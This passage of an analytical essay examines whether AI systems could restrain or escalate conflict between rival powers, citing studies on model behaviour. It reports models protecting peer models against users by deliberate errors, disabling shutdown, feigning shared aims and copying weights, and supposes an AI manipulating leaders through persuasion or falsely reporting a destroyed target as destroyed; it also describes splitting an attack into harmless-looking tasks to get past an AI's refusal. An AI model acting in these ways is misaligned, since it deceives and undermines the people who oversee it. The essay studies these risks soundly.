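Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that all the models they tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, sometimes protected another model against their users' wishes. The models did this by deliberately making errors, disabling shutdown processes, pretending to share their users' aims, or copying the other model's weights to another location. If today's models already treated each other as rivals, one might instead expect them to welcome another model's shutdown.

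Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) offers two possible explanations for why the models protected other models. They may have picked up ideas about loyalty and survival from human writing, or their training to avoid harm may have led them to treat deleting another AI as harmful. Neither explanation requires the models to have long-term plans, so the experiments are only weak evidence against instrumental convergence. Protecting another model is also a poor test of rivalry unless that model obstructs the first one's goals. For human leaders, the more immediate worry is that A's AI might side with B's.

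### Whether AI advice could restrain human leaders

An AI that only advised A's leaders might argue strongly for restraint. It could tell them that an attack would probably fail, that B was further behind than they feared, or that B would accept a settlement. But a president who wanted a war could overrule it as easily as Eisenhower overruled advisers who wanted to attack China in 1955.

Leaders could also keep asking until they got the answer they wanted. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers to a crisis question matched only 43% of the time. If an AI recommended an attack in one answer out of ten, and its answers were independent, an official who asked seven times would have a better than even chance of getting at least one such answer.

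The models' advice also depends on the wording and setting. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 10% of answers when advising the United States and 31% when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A superintelligence would presumably be more consistent, but A might have several advanced systems, and its leaders could quote whichever one agreed with them.

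Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. This skill could help an honest AI adviser prevent a war, but it would also help an AI that wanted to eliminate its rival. Such an AI could exaggerate B's progress so that A's leaders decide on their own to disarm B.

Leaders might eventually lose the ability to reject an AI's advice. *Against racing to AGI* describes a gradual takeover in which competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to AI, until they no longer control the outcome. This could happen even if every system did what its user intended. A government that feared losing a brief lead would be under particular pressure to let AI make its military decisions.

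### Whether an AI could stop an attack by refusing

An AI's refusal to help would restrain A's leaders more directly than its advice. If an attack needed skills that only one AI had, they couldn't carry it out without that AI. They could retrain it to obey, which would take time, or switch to an older model, which might not be good enough. A six-month delay would hardly matter to a leader with a ten-year lead, but it would use up half of a one-year lead, so refusal is most useful when the lead is short, which is also when the temptation to attack is strongest.

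Leaders might get around it, though. They could tell the AI that B was about to strike, which might work on a model whose restraint weakens under pressure, as GPT-5.2's did in Payne's games. Or they could divide the attack into tasks that looked harmless, such as mapping a network or testing software, and give each to a separate copy. A superintelligence would be harder to deceive, but it would still need reliable information from outside the government to check what its leaders told it.

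An AI might also refuse without admitting it. If the behaviour Potter and colleagues found persisted in more capable systems, an AI told to destroy B's models might leave them running and report success. A's leaders could then threaten B, believing they had disarmed it.
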